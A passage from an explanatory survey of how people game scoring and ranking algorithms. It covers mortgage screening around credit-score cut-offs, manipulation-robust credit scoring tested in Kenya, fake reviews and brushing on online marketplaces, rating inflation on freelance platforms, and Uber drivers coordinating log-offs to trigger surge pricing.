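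Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) looked for signs of this in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* They studied subprime mortgages for which borrowers had supplied little proof of income. If lenders check all applicants with equal care, a borrower with a score of 621 should be very slightly safer than one with 619. Investors bought about twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below it, and those just above 620 defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often. The researchers concluded that lenders had checked applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan easily.

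Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at the cut-off but dispute the reason. A lender will pay for a thorough check only when the applicant looks risky enough. Lenders who followed the advice from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would check everyone below 620 more carefully, including people whose loans they planned to keep. Defaults would then be higher just above the cut-off even if nobody sold a mortgage. Bubb and Kaufman also found that defaults could jump at a cut-off where the share of loans sold did not, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

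Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defend that explanation for one part of the market. They find that easier sales were linked to weaker checks in subprime loans with little paperwork, which private investors bought, but not in loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both sides agree that lenders checked less above the line, but they disagree about whether the prospect of selling the loan was the cause. The jump in defaults alone doesn't show which side is right.

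*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) supports the case that lenders gamed investors with evidence that does not depend on the cut-off. It covers securitized subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, interest rates depended increasingly on the facts lenders reported to investors and less on anything else lenders knew. Later borrowers were riskier than earlier ones who looked the same on paper. A default model fitted to the early loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones, and its errors were largest for borrowers about whom unreported information mattered most.

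Suppose lenders interview everyone who scores 630 and reject the riskiest third, and 6% of the rest default. A model trained on these loans will predict a 6% default rate for a score of 630. If lenders stop interviewing, the riskiest third get loans too. If 18% of them default, the overall rate rises to 10% (two-thirds of 6% plus one-third of 18%), although nobody's score has changed. This is the Lucas critique applied to mortgages, because the old relationship between scores and defaults depended on interviews that lenders no longer had a reason to conduct.

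### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them by how they use their phones. By 2018 about 27% of the country's adults had a digital loan outstanding. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

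To learn how ordinary users respond, they ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so their app paid people according to what it inferred about them, for example that they had a high income. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and the battery level.

The researchers began by measuring how hard each behaviour was to change. In the model from Hennessy and Goodhart described earlier, people inflate a feature by β/c, the reward for each unit divided by a cost parameter, so the researchers could calculate c from a known reward and the observed response. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which revealed their normal behaviour. In others the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every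 incoming call. A few offers deducted money instead.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Weekly change for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

Texts were easier to change than calls, outgoing calls easier than incoming ones, and simple counts easier than averages. Some of the features that best predicted income or intelligence, including the phone's average battery level, were also easy to change. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Deducting the same amount for everyone cannot correct for this difference, so the number of texts partly measures skill at gaming.

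A standard model chooses the weights α and β that make the average of (y − α − βx)² as small as possible, where x is a person's normal behaviour and y is the payment they ought to get. Björkegren and colleagues replace x with x + β/c, the behaviour they expect once people know the weights, and let c vary from person to person. They therefore minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The new weights fit normal behaviour slightly less well but should fit better once people respond to them. For income, the standard formula added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With c at 0.035, that deduction alone should lead people to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust formula cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which should lead them to send only about three fewer. It also ignored texts received, kept most of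 the weight on calls, and added a small deduction for evening texts, which are harder to change.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them to a standard or a robust formula. Some participants learned only the goal, while others saw the weights and a calculator that worked out their payment. The table gives the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received, as a root mean square across all the characteristics tested.

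| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard formula's error by 23%. If a lender using a secret standard formula had to publish its formula, switching to the robust version would limit the increase in error to 9.3%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, put this figure at about 8%. The robust formula performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when secret. Its advantage over the standard formula under disclosure is statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone.

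Secrecy worked mainly because people guessed wrong about what the formula rewarded. When participants knew only the goal, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the formula rewarded. When they saw the weights, the share was 75.4%, but their responses still varied a great deal. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites this variation in its argument against models that assume everyone responds perfectly.

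The 23% is probably higher than the loss from disclosing a typical formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they chose which characteristics to test partly by whether the standard and robust formulas differed enough. This criterion was not in their registered plan, and they acknowledge that it favours formulas that are sensitive to manipulation. The phone data also explained under 3% of the variation in income. On the other hand, participants faced each challenge for only a week, the average payment was about $4 or less, and nobody was selling exploits. Borrowers with months to experiment and a larger loan at stake might do more damage.

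Lenders might prefer to keep a standard formula and retrain it whenever behaviour changes. In simulations based on how hard Kenyans found it to change their behaviour, retraining nearly matched the robust formula's performance after about four rounds, then began to do worse. It may also be possible to estimate this difficulty without an experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, including specialists and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, a formula based on them still clearly improved predictions of income, but it made almost no difference to predictions of intelligence.

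### New data in American scores

American scores have also begun to use more kinds of data. In June 2025 FICO announced versions that include buy-now-pay-later loans, the short instalment plans that shops offer at checkout. The following month the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said that lenders could use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, for mortgages sold to the two companies. VantageScore 4.0 can include rent and utility payments when a credit bureau has them, and it also uses changes in a borrower's balances over time.

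Some kinds of gaming are harder when a score uses a longer record. Paying off a card just before applying works if the score uses only the latest balance, but much less well if it also uses balances from the previous two years. Rent payments are hard to fake when the landlord is a large company, though a tenant whose landlord is a relative might find it easier to arrange a good report.

Checking more credit history is much less effective at exposing piggybacking, in which a borrower pays to be added to a stranger's account, because the stranger really has paid on time for years. Companies were still advertising places on such accounts in 2025.

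## Online marketplaces since the 2000s: fake reviews and bought rankings

A new shop on an online marketplace, like a borrower with no credit history, needs a good record to win the business that would give it one. But a shop's record consists of sales and reviews, which take days rather than years to add, and sellers soon found they could buy both.

A marketplace tries to put the products that buyers will like best at the top of its search results. It cannot know these in advance, so it relies on proxies left by earlier buyers, such as a product's sales, number of reviews and ratings, and how recent these are. Amazon keeps its formulas secret, but Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021), in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work*, report that ratings affect its search results. Amazon also publishes a Best Seller Rank, which orders products by their sales over a certain period.

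A high position brings a product more sales and reviews, which then help to keep it there. Suppose two sellers list identical kettles on a marketplace that ranks them by sales over the past four weeks. Whichever kettle is in first place sells 10 a week, and the other sells 4. One seller pays for 20 fake orders in the first week and takes first place. By the end of the fifth week the fake orders no longer count, but that seller has made 40 genuine sales in the past four weeks and the rival has made 16. The seller therefore keeps first place even though the marketplace counts only recent sales. This advantage may still fade if the kettle disappoints buyers and they rate it badly.

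### Hotels and restaurants

Researchers can rarely tell that a review is fake just by reading it, so early studies looked for patterns. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Bad service should produce bad reviews on both sites, but fakes should appear mainly on TripAdvisor.

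The two sites might also attract different kinds of traveller, so the researchers compared hotels whose neighbours had different motives to cheat. They expected an independent hotel whose owner had no others to gain the most from fake reviews, and a chain hotel whose owner had several to gain the least. For example, one- and two-star reviews might make up 15% of the total on Expedia and 20% on TripAdvisor for hotels next to a chain hotel, but 15% and 24% for hotels next to a small independent. The five-point gap could reflect who uses each site, but the extra four points would suggest that the independent's owner is posting fake negative reviews of its neighbours.

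The real data showed this pattern. Hotels with a strong motive to cheat had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, and their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews. The extra five-star reviews might be genuine, for example if TripAdvisor's users like small hotels more than Expedia's do. The neighbours' extra low ratings are harder to explain this way, because guests have little reason to dislike a hotel based on who owns the one next door.

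Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurants on Yelp, a review site whose software filters out reviews it flags as suspicious. They used the filtered reviews, about 16% of all restaurant reviews, as a rough measure of fraud. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants cheated less, since diners already know what to expect from them and Yelp matters less to their business. Restaurants that faced more competition received more fake negative reviews.

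Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so the study could have measured the filter's biases rather than the restaurants' behaviour. For instance, if the filter tends to flag reviews of little-known restaurants, those restaurants will seem to cheat more. Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against businesses that Yelp's undercover operation had caught trying to buy reviews, and these supported the main findings. Alabama Public Radio (2013) pointed out a grey area that neither dataset resolves, in which an owner encourages customers to post reviews and tells them how.

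### Fake orders on Taobao

On Taobao, the Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, sellers faked whole transactions, a practice known as brushing. A seller pays someone to place an order, sends an empty parcel or nothing at all, and refunds the price. The "buyer" then confirms delivery and leaves a good review. This raises both the shop's recorded sales and its reputation score.

Intermediaries organised the trade on websites where sellers posted fake orders for workers to place. Sellers typically paid workers about 50 cents an order, according to Digital Commerce 360. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues followed five of these sites for two months in all and found more than 11,000 sellers, who had posted at least 219,000 fake orders. These sellers built their reputations at least ten times as fast as honest ones, and Taobao detected and punished only 2.2% of them.

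Honest sellers then had to compete with the inflated figures. A cosmetics seller quoted by Fortune (2016) thought it "practically impossible" for a newcomer to start a shop without fake orders. One brushing company advertised that sellers could no longer simply buy from themselves: "You need a professional network to help." For some sellers, the service had become a normal expense of entering the market, as search engine optimization had for many websites.

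Taobao's security department detected more than 8 million fake buyer accounts in 2013, with purchases worth over 10 billion yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *Taobao Seller Sabotages Competition, Receives Jail Sentence*. These figures are a minimum for the size of the trade, and they don't show what share of it escaped detection. The authorities fined one brushing company around 100,000 yuan after it had earned more than 2 million, so it kept about 95% of the money.

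Taobao also demoted shops that appeared to be buying orders, which gave sellers a way to attack each other. One seller arranged fake orders for a competitor, and Taobao lowered the competitor's search rank. Sixth Tone put the competitor's losses at 159,000 yuan. Google's Penguin update had given website owners the same way to attack rivals.

Xu, who had worked on the study at William & Mary, told the university that he knew of no brushing on Amazon or eBay but that their similar reputation systems made it possible. Journalists later found that sellers were sending packages to random addresses registered with Amazon accounts so that the sellers could post reviews in the recipients' names.

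### Amazon sellers and Facebook groups

The most detailed evidence on fake reviews comes from the Facebook groups where Amazon sellers bought them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) found about 23 of these groups on an average day in 2020. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day, though many people belonged to several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

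A seller posted a photo of the product, and anyone interested replied by private message. The seller then sent search terms rather than a link, because Amazon might have traced a link. The reviewer found the product, bought it at full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunded the money through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, $6.24 on average.

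He and colleagues set out the cost of one review. If the product sells for P and costs MC to make, and the seller offers no extra payment, then

cost = MC + P × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission)

The rest of the price comes back to the seller as revenue from the sale. With tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8%, two products that both sell for $25 give very different results:

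| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

If a product is cheaper to make than its competitor because it is worse, its seller has more reason to cheat. But in a model published by Dellarocas in 2006, sellers of good products can gain most from fake reviews, which then work like advertising and leave buyers better informed.

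To find out which was right, research assistants joined the groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. Few of the products were new or badly rated. They averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and only about 8% had no reviews, although earlier campaigns may have raised their ratings and review counts. Sales had usually been falling before the seller began recruiting.

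During the campaigns, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews each week nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, including some to the paid reviewers. Products also moved up in search results, and their position number fell by about a third.

Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not explain all of this. A better test came in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers just before or during this purge but gained hardly any reviews. He and colleagues compared these products with 1,307 whose sellers started at other times. The purchased reviews lowered a product's sales rank, where a smaller number is better, by about 31%. (The paper's figure of 45.5% measures the same gap against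 the smaller number.) The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, which could have affected the result. But the researchers found no such gap when they repeated the comparison as if the purge had happened four weeks later, with the pandemic still under way.

The gains did not last once sellers stopped buying reviews. Ratings began to fall within a week or two and ended lower than when the campaign started. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did worst, with more than 20% of their new ratings at one star two months later. This is strong evidence against the idea that fake reviews mainly help good new products get noticed. Some buyers may have left one star to correct an inflated average rather than to describe the product, but they had also expected a better product.

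Sales also fell, even though the products kept most of their improved search position for at least two months. An early boost can therefore keep a product visible after buyers have turned against it.

### Rating inflation on freelance platforms

Ratings can also become misleading when every rater is a real customer. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large platform where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. Its rules made fake reviews impractical. Employers could rate only freelancers they had paid, each rating counted in proportion to the value of the job, and profiles gave most prominence to the previous six months. Employers and freelancers also rated each other before seeing the rating they had received, so neither could retaliate with a bad score.

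Even so, the average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. To check whether freelancers had simply improved, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments became more favourable, but by much less than the stars, and inflation accounted for more than half of the rise in ratings over six years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

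The platform had also begun asking employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the person again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer publicly. Of those who said they definitely would not, 28.4% still gave more than four stars publicly. Over the following months, private feedback got worse while public ratings for the same jobs kept rising.

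Filippas and colleagues attribute this to the harm a bad rating does. When the average is 3.7, four stars is a good rating. But between 2014 and 2016, only about 9% of ratings were four stars or lower, so a four-star rating could make a freelancer lose work. A mildly disappointed employer who does not want to damage a freelancer's career therefore gives five stars. This raises the average slightly and makes four stars even more damaging for the next freelancer.

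A later change on the platform supports this account. After ten months, it began to publish each freelancer's average private score, grouping the responses so that freelancers usually could not tell which employer had given which score. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but their answers now affected freelancers' prospects. Private scores immediately began to rise, while the written comments changed little. The researchers also found rising average scores on four other platforms, including one for short-term home rentals.

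Most of these employers wanted to be kind, not to manipulate a ranking. The effect on the algorithm is the same, because its input changed without any change in the quality of the work. Some freelancers add to the pressure by accepting lower pay in exchange for a good review, which is gaming in the ordinary sense.

### A score that freelancers could not work out

Nearly all ratings on one freelancing platform were perfect, so the platform introduced a new score and kept its formula secret. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) followed the platform's freelancers for more than three years through interviews, documents and observation as a registered user. Some freelancers' scores fell after a job that had apparently gone well, and others saw no change. Those who thought they had worked out the formula could not confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or seemed to work differently for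 someone else.

The new score did distinguish between freelancers, but its secrecy made a high score hard to earn honestly as well as hard to game. One highly rated freelancer compared it to getting a grade without knowing the criteria, and asked "how are you supposed to improve?" The platform offered no appeal. Rahman's freelancers could lose their income, whereas participants in the Kenyan phone experiment, who also had to guess at a secret formula, lost at most a small payment.

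Some workers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others took on less work through the platform. Their reaction depended on how much they needed the platform and whether their score had dropped. According to Marxist Sociology Blog's *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), those who relied on it and had lost points tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, even though the platform could suspend them for this. The platform earned nothing from those jobs, so opaque scoring reduced gaming but also reduced the platform's revenue.

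### Filters and purchase checks

Review sites first used filters, such as Yelp's, that automatically remove suspicious reviews. Amazon's filters seem to target fake reviews fairly well. In the study by He and colleagues, Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers bought reviews, compared with 23% for similar products whose sellers the researchers had not seen buying any. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer text, which sellers ask for when they buy reviews. The 23% could include honest reviews that Amazon removed by mistake, or fakes bought through channels the researchers did not monitor.

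Amazon deleted fake reviews too slowly to make buying them unprofitable. Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for more than 53 days, and the average was over 100 days, while half of the campaigns to buy reviews lasted six days or less. Sherry He and colleagues saw no sign that Amazon banned the sellers or lowered their products in search results. They suggest demoting a product when Amazon deletes its fake reviews, which would remove the longest-lasting part of the seller's gain.

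Amazon reported blocking more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022 and more than 250 million in 2023. These figures include only the reviews Amazon caught, using its own definition of a fake. The increase could mean that its filters improved, that sellers posted more fakes, or both.

Sellers' agents also study the filters. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports, based on interviews, that agents advised paid reviewers to use accounts with an Amazon Prime subscription and to review things they had bought for themselves. Some reviewers gave low ratings to good products from sellers who had not paid them, so that their profiles would look balanced. A filter that treats accounts with only five-star reviews as suspicious can therefore lead paid reviewers to lower the ratings of honest sellers.

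Amazon labels a review "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. This label did little against the Facebook trade because those reviewers did buy the product, and 98% of the reviews Amazon later deleted had the label. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) also mentions sellers who take over the reviews of a different product.

The purchase requirement deters fake attacks on competitors more than it deters self-promotion. A seller who buys a review for their own $25 product gets most of the price back. Someone who posts a verified one-star review of a rival's product has to buy it from the rival, and other competitors may get the benefit. All the reviews that He and colleagues saw sellers buying were positive, whereas fake negative reviews were common on TripAdvisor and Yelp, where they cost almost nothing to post.

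### Lawsuits and laws

Amazon began suing intermediaries in 2015, starting with more than 1,000 people who had offered reviews for sale on Fiverr, a site for small freelance jobs. In 2022 it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. The cases closed some businesses, but starting a new group is free. Osborne (2026) found in *Five Stars Only* that black markets for reviews on Amazon and Google Maps still operated openly, often through Facebook.

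Governments first used general laws against deceptive advertising to fight fake reviews. In 2013, New York authorities fined 19 firms a total of $350,000, an average of about $18,000 each, according to MetroMBA's *BU, Harvard Professors Publish Research on Fraudulent Yelp Reviews*. In February 2019, the FTC brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site, against a company that sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon.

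The FTC adopted a rule specifically on fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule bans six practices and allows penalties of up to $53,088 for each violation. The banned practices include buying or selling fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive (or negative), and suppressing bad ones. If a fake review earns a seller $50, a one in a thousand chance of the maximum penalty would cancel the expected gain. However, the agency may struggle to reach many sellers abroad. A study by He and colleagues found American trademark records for about 70% of the products it covered, and 84% of these belonged to sellers in China.

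The rule also doesn't cover platforms that only host other people's reviews. Liu (2023), who has modelled the problem, warns that bans on sellers may fail if they ignore what the platform gains from manipulation. When someone buys the $25 product above in order to write a fake review, Amazon collects a $2 commission. Fake reviews may also bring it genuine sales. But it could lose far more if shoppers stopped trusting its ratings, and He and colleagues could not tell which consideration explained its leniency.

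In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act bans fake reviews and requires any business that publishes reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent them. When the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer and competition regulator, opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020, it had to go to court to enforce consumer law. Since April 2025, the regulator has been able to fine companies directly under the act, up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Google and Amazon both gave it formal commitments in 2025 to detect fakes faster and punish the businesses behind them. Amazon's commitments also cover sellers who attach another product's reviews to their own product.

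### AI-written reviews

Language models have made a convincing review almost free to write. On Amazon this removes only a small part of the cost of a fake review, because the seller still has to refund the reviewer for the product. It makes more difference on sites where anyone can post. It also helps paid reviewers. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* reports that some of them found long, positive reviews hard to write. The US rule against fake reviews applies whether a person or an AI wrote them.

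In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined nearly 30,000 reviews of popular Amazon products and classified about 3% as AI-written. Most of the reviews it classified as AI-written were marked as verified purchases. Some may have been honest, since a buyer can ask a chatbot to put a real opinion into words. Detecting AI text is therefore a poor way to find fake reviews, and it also misses fakes that people wrote.

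In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that participants trying to tell real reviews from AI-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Software that detects fake reviews from their text often appears more accurate than it is. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* showed this before AI-written reviews were common. Many earlier tests had compared fakes written by paid volunteers with supposedly honest reviews from Amazon, so a program could succeed by recognising where a text came from. When true and false reviews came from the same source and from people with the same experience of the product, accuracy was 60% to 70%, compared with about 88% when both source and experience differed.

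*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) looks at who reviewed what and ignores the wording of the reviews. Members of a Facebook group choose from the same offers, so products whose sellers buy reviews there share unusually many reviewers. Writing the reviews with AI does not hide this overlap. Outsiders need a great many reviews to detect it, and Amazon has made reviews harder to collect. Its safeguards against automated copying, a method AI companies also use to gather product information, have hidden reviews from some genuine shoppers since late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026).

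Sellers could break up the pattern by recruiting people who had never reviewed for anyone else. But the sellers in the Facebook groups wanted reviewers with a history of reviews, because a new account with a single five-star review is easy to suspect.

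## Ride-hailing and delivery since 2014: drivers against surge pricing and dispatch

An Amazon seller has to find and repay a reviewer for each fake review, but a driver can change a ride-hailing algorithm's input just by switching off an app, and fares may respond within minutes.

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft use one algorithm, known as dispatch, to choose which driver to offer a trip, and another to set the fare. The platform wants a driver who will reach the passenger quickly, and it estimates this mainly from the location that each driver's phone reports. In 2019 Uber's standard service from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, D.C., charged $7.21 in fixed fees, 80 cents a mile and 30 cents a minute, according to Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*. A five-mile trip that took 15 minutes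 would cost $15.71. Uber added a surge fee when too few drivers were available.

The surge fee encourages riders to wait and drivers to come. Uber keeps its formula secret, but the fee rises when few logged-in drivers are free compared with the number of riders. The algorithm uses the count of logged-in drivers as a proxy for the number willing to work, so it misses a driver who logs off but waits in the airport car park, still available.

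### Logging off until the surge

Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson did some of the earliest research on this exploit. They interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on the online drivers' forum UberPeople. In one exchange, published by the University of Warwick in August 2017, a driver told the others to "stay logged off until surge". When someone warned that Uber would notice, the driver replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week.

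Drivers also found ways around UberPOOL, a service that puts several passengers in one car. Some accepted the first passenger and then logged off to avoid a detour for a second. Others ignored every UberPOOL request, and one of them reported that Uber stopped sending them after two or three days.

The researchers concluded that drivers used forums to guess how the system worked, and that hearing similar stories from others created "an urge to act" (quoted in Solman, 2017, *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*). The posts show that drivers tried to cause surges together, but not how often they succeeded. Strangers on a forum also had no way to check who had really logged off.

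Drivers at an airport can coordinate because they can see one another. In May 2019 a local television station, WJLA, filmed drivers at Reagan National who admitted to manipulating surge pricing. Youn (2019) reported their account in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*. The drivers knew when each plane would land, and about five minutes earlier they all switched off their apps. The surge rose to $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and then they logged back in and collected it. They said they could no longer cover their expenses and that Uber was keeping 35% to 40% of the fare.

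Uber replied that the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said that drivers who did this could lose their accounts, and that most of its drivers earned $20 an hour on average. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, did not deny the practice and argued that the drivers were acting within the companies' terms to cover their basic needs. Zalmanson told Youn that only Uber could detect such surges with near certainty, so outsiders could not check Uber's claim that they were not widespread.

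### A game between two drivers

Schröder and colleagues use a simple game to explain when a log-off pays. Two drivers wait for riders, and each chooses whether to stay online or log off for a moment. If there are fewer drivers online than riders, the fare is

fare = base fare + maximum surge × (riders − drivers online) / riders

In an example with two drivers, the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $10, and there are 1.5 riders on average, who will pay any price. If both drivers stay online, there is no surge, and each has a 75% chance of a $10 trip and earns $7.50 on average. If one logs off, the fare rises to $10 + $10 × 0.5/1.5 = $13.33. The driver who stayed online is certain to get a rider. The other logs back in quickly enough to get the higher fare, but finds a second rider half the time and so earns $6.67 on average. If both log off, the fare reaches $20, and each again has a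 75% chance of a trip and earns $15 on average.

| Average earnings | 1.5 riders | 1.8 riders |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $7.50 each | $9.00 each |
| One logs off: driver who stays online | $13.33 | $14.44 |
| One logs off: driver who logs off | $6.67 | $11.56 |
| Both log off | $15.00 each | $18.00 each |

With two drivers and an average of 1.5 riders, a driver who logs off loses 83 cents compared with staying online if the other stays online, but gains $1.67 if the other has also logged off. Each driver therefore does best by copying the other, and both earn much more if they can trust each other to log off. With an average of 1.8 riders, logging off earns a driver more whatever the other does, because a second rider is likely to be waiting. This becomes true at about 1.58 riders.

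Drivers find it harder to cooperate in logging off if riders refuse high fares, since those who log off may then have no riders left to carry. Cooperation is also harder in a larger group, because when many drivers log off, each would earn more by staying online and taking a rider at the higher fare.

To see what a large group could gain, Schröder and colleagues modelled an airport with 160 drivers and two potential riders a minute. If everyone stayed online, drivers earned $12 an hour. The average across all drivers rose to $14.39 if about 57% of them were offline at any time, but offline drivers earned nothing, so the group had to take turns going offline. When the simulation limited each driver's time offline to 20 minutes, it produced repeated short surges.

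### What the prices show

They then looked for such surges in real prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents.

At Reagan National, the long surges during rush hour occurred because trips take longer in heavy traffic, which leaves fewer drivers free. But on 4 June, surges of around $10 that lasted about 20 minutes kept recurring between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., mostly after the traffic had cleared. The evening surges correlated only weakly with the number of seats on arriving planes, at 0.31 at most. Uber's premium service, Uber Black, hardly surged that day. If drivers caused the short surges, they were still using the exploit more than two weeks after the television report.

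Prices followed a similar pattern in several other places, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, but Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surges. The researchers think drivers probably caused many of the surges that resemble Reagan National's, but acknowledge that their results "do not directly imply" this. They had no record of how many drivers were online, and the number of seats on a plane is only a rough guide to how many passengers want an Uber. All 12 train stations in the data had fairly strong surges, which could simply mean that many passengers leave a train at once. The simulation adds little evidence, since its surges last about 20 minutes partly because of the limit the researchers chose. The case is convincing for Reagan National, where drivers described what they did, but much more tentative elsewhere.

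A cap on the surge fee followed the first reports from the airport. Schröder and colleagues doubt that caps work, because more drivers can go offline in response. Suppose an airport has as many drivers as riders, the base fare is $10, and the most that each rider will pay is spread evenly between $10 and $30. Drivers as a group earn most with a $5 surge. A quarter of riders give up, but the others pay $15, so average earnings rise from $10 to $11.25 per driver. If the surge would reach $20 with everyone offline, a quarter of the drivers have to log off to produce a $5 surge. If it would reach only $10, half of them have to log off, and riders still pay $15.

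This argument has limits, since a maximum below $5 would still hold the fare down. The model also assumes that lowering the maximum makes the surge build more slowly as drivers log off, whereas a cap that only cut off the highest fees would not require more drivers to log off. In the two-driver game, halving the maximum surge to $5 removes the reason to log off when there are 1.5 riders, but not when there are 1.8. The researchers prefer measures that make drivers compete harder for riders, such as shared rides and better public transport.

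### Flat and multiplied surge

Surge pricing also affects which trips drivers accept. Uber used to multiply the fare during a surge, so "1.6x" on a driver's map meant 60% more for any trip from that area. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, show why this rewards drivers for refusing short trips. The platform fixes the rate when a trip begins, so a driver on a long trip keeps earning the surge rate after the surge has ended, while a driver who finishes a short trip may have to take the next one at the normal rate.

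Suppose a driver normally earns 50 cents a minute and has 40 minutes left to work. A surge has doubled the rate but will end in 10 minutes. The app offers a 10-minute trip. If the driver refuses it, a 37-minute trip will come along in 3 minutes. In the table, a driver who accepts the short trip then works the remaining 30 minutes at the normal rate.

| Earnings over 40 minutes | Surge doubles the fare | Surge adds $10 |
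|---|---|---|
| Accept the short trip | $25.00 | $30.00 |
| Refuse it and wait for the long one | $37.00 | $28.50 |

Outside a surge, drivers may instead earn more by refusing long trips and waiting, because a long trip at the normal rate can keep them busy through the next surge. In both cases, the refused trips go to other drivers, who earn less as a result, and passengers wait longer.

Uber switched to adding a fixed sum to each trip, with an adjustment for very long ones. Both payment rules in the example add $10 to a 20-minute trip, but the fixed sum gives the short trip a much larger share of the surge. Garg and Nazerzadeh derive an incentive-compatible payment rule, meaning that drivers earn the most by accepting every trip. Under that rule, short surge trips pay more per minute than long ones, and Uber's simpler version comes close to it.

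Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California, and the paper presents the theory behind Uber's change. But the argument can be checked without trusting the company, and the researchers also tested it on data from another service, RideAustin. Flat surge again matched the value to drivers of trips of different lengths more closely than multiplied surge did. The model leaves out where a trip ends, so a driver may still have good reason to refuse one to a remote suburb. A flat payment also doesn't discourage log-offs, since the surge in the two-driver game is already a sum added to the base fare.

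### #DeclineNow

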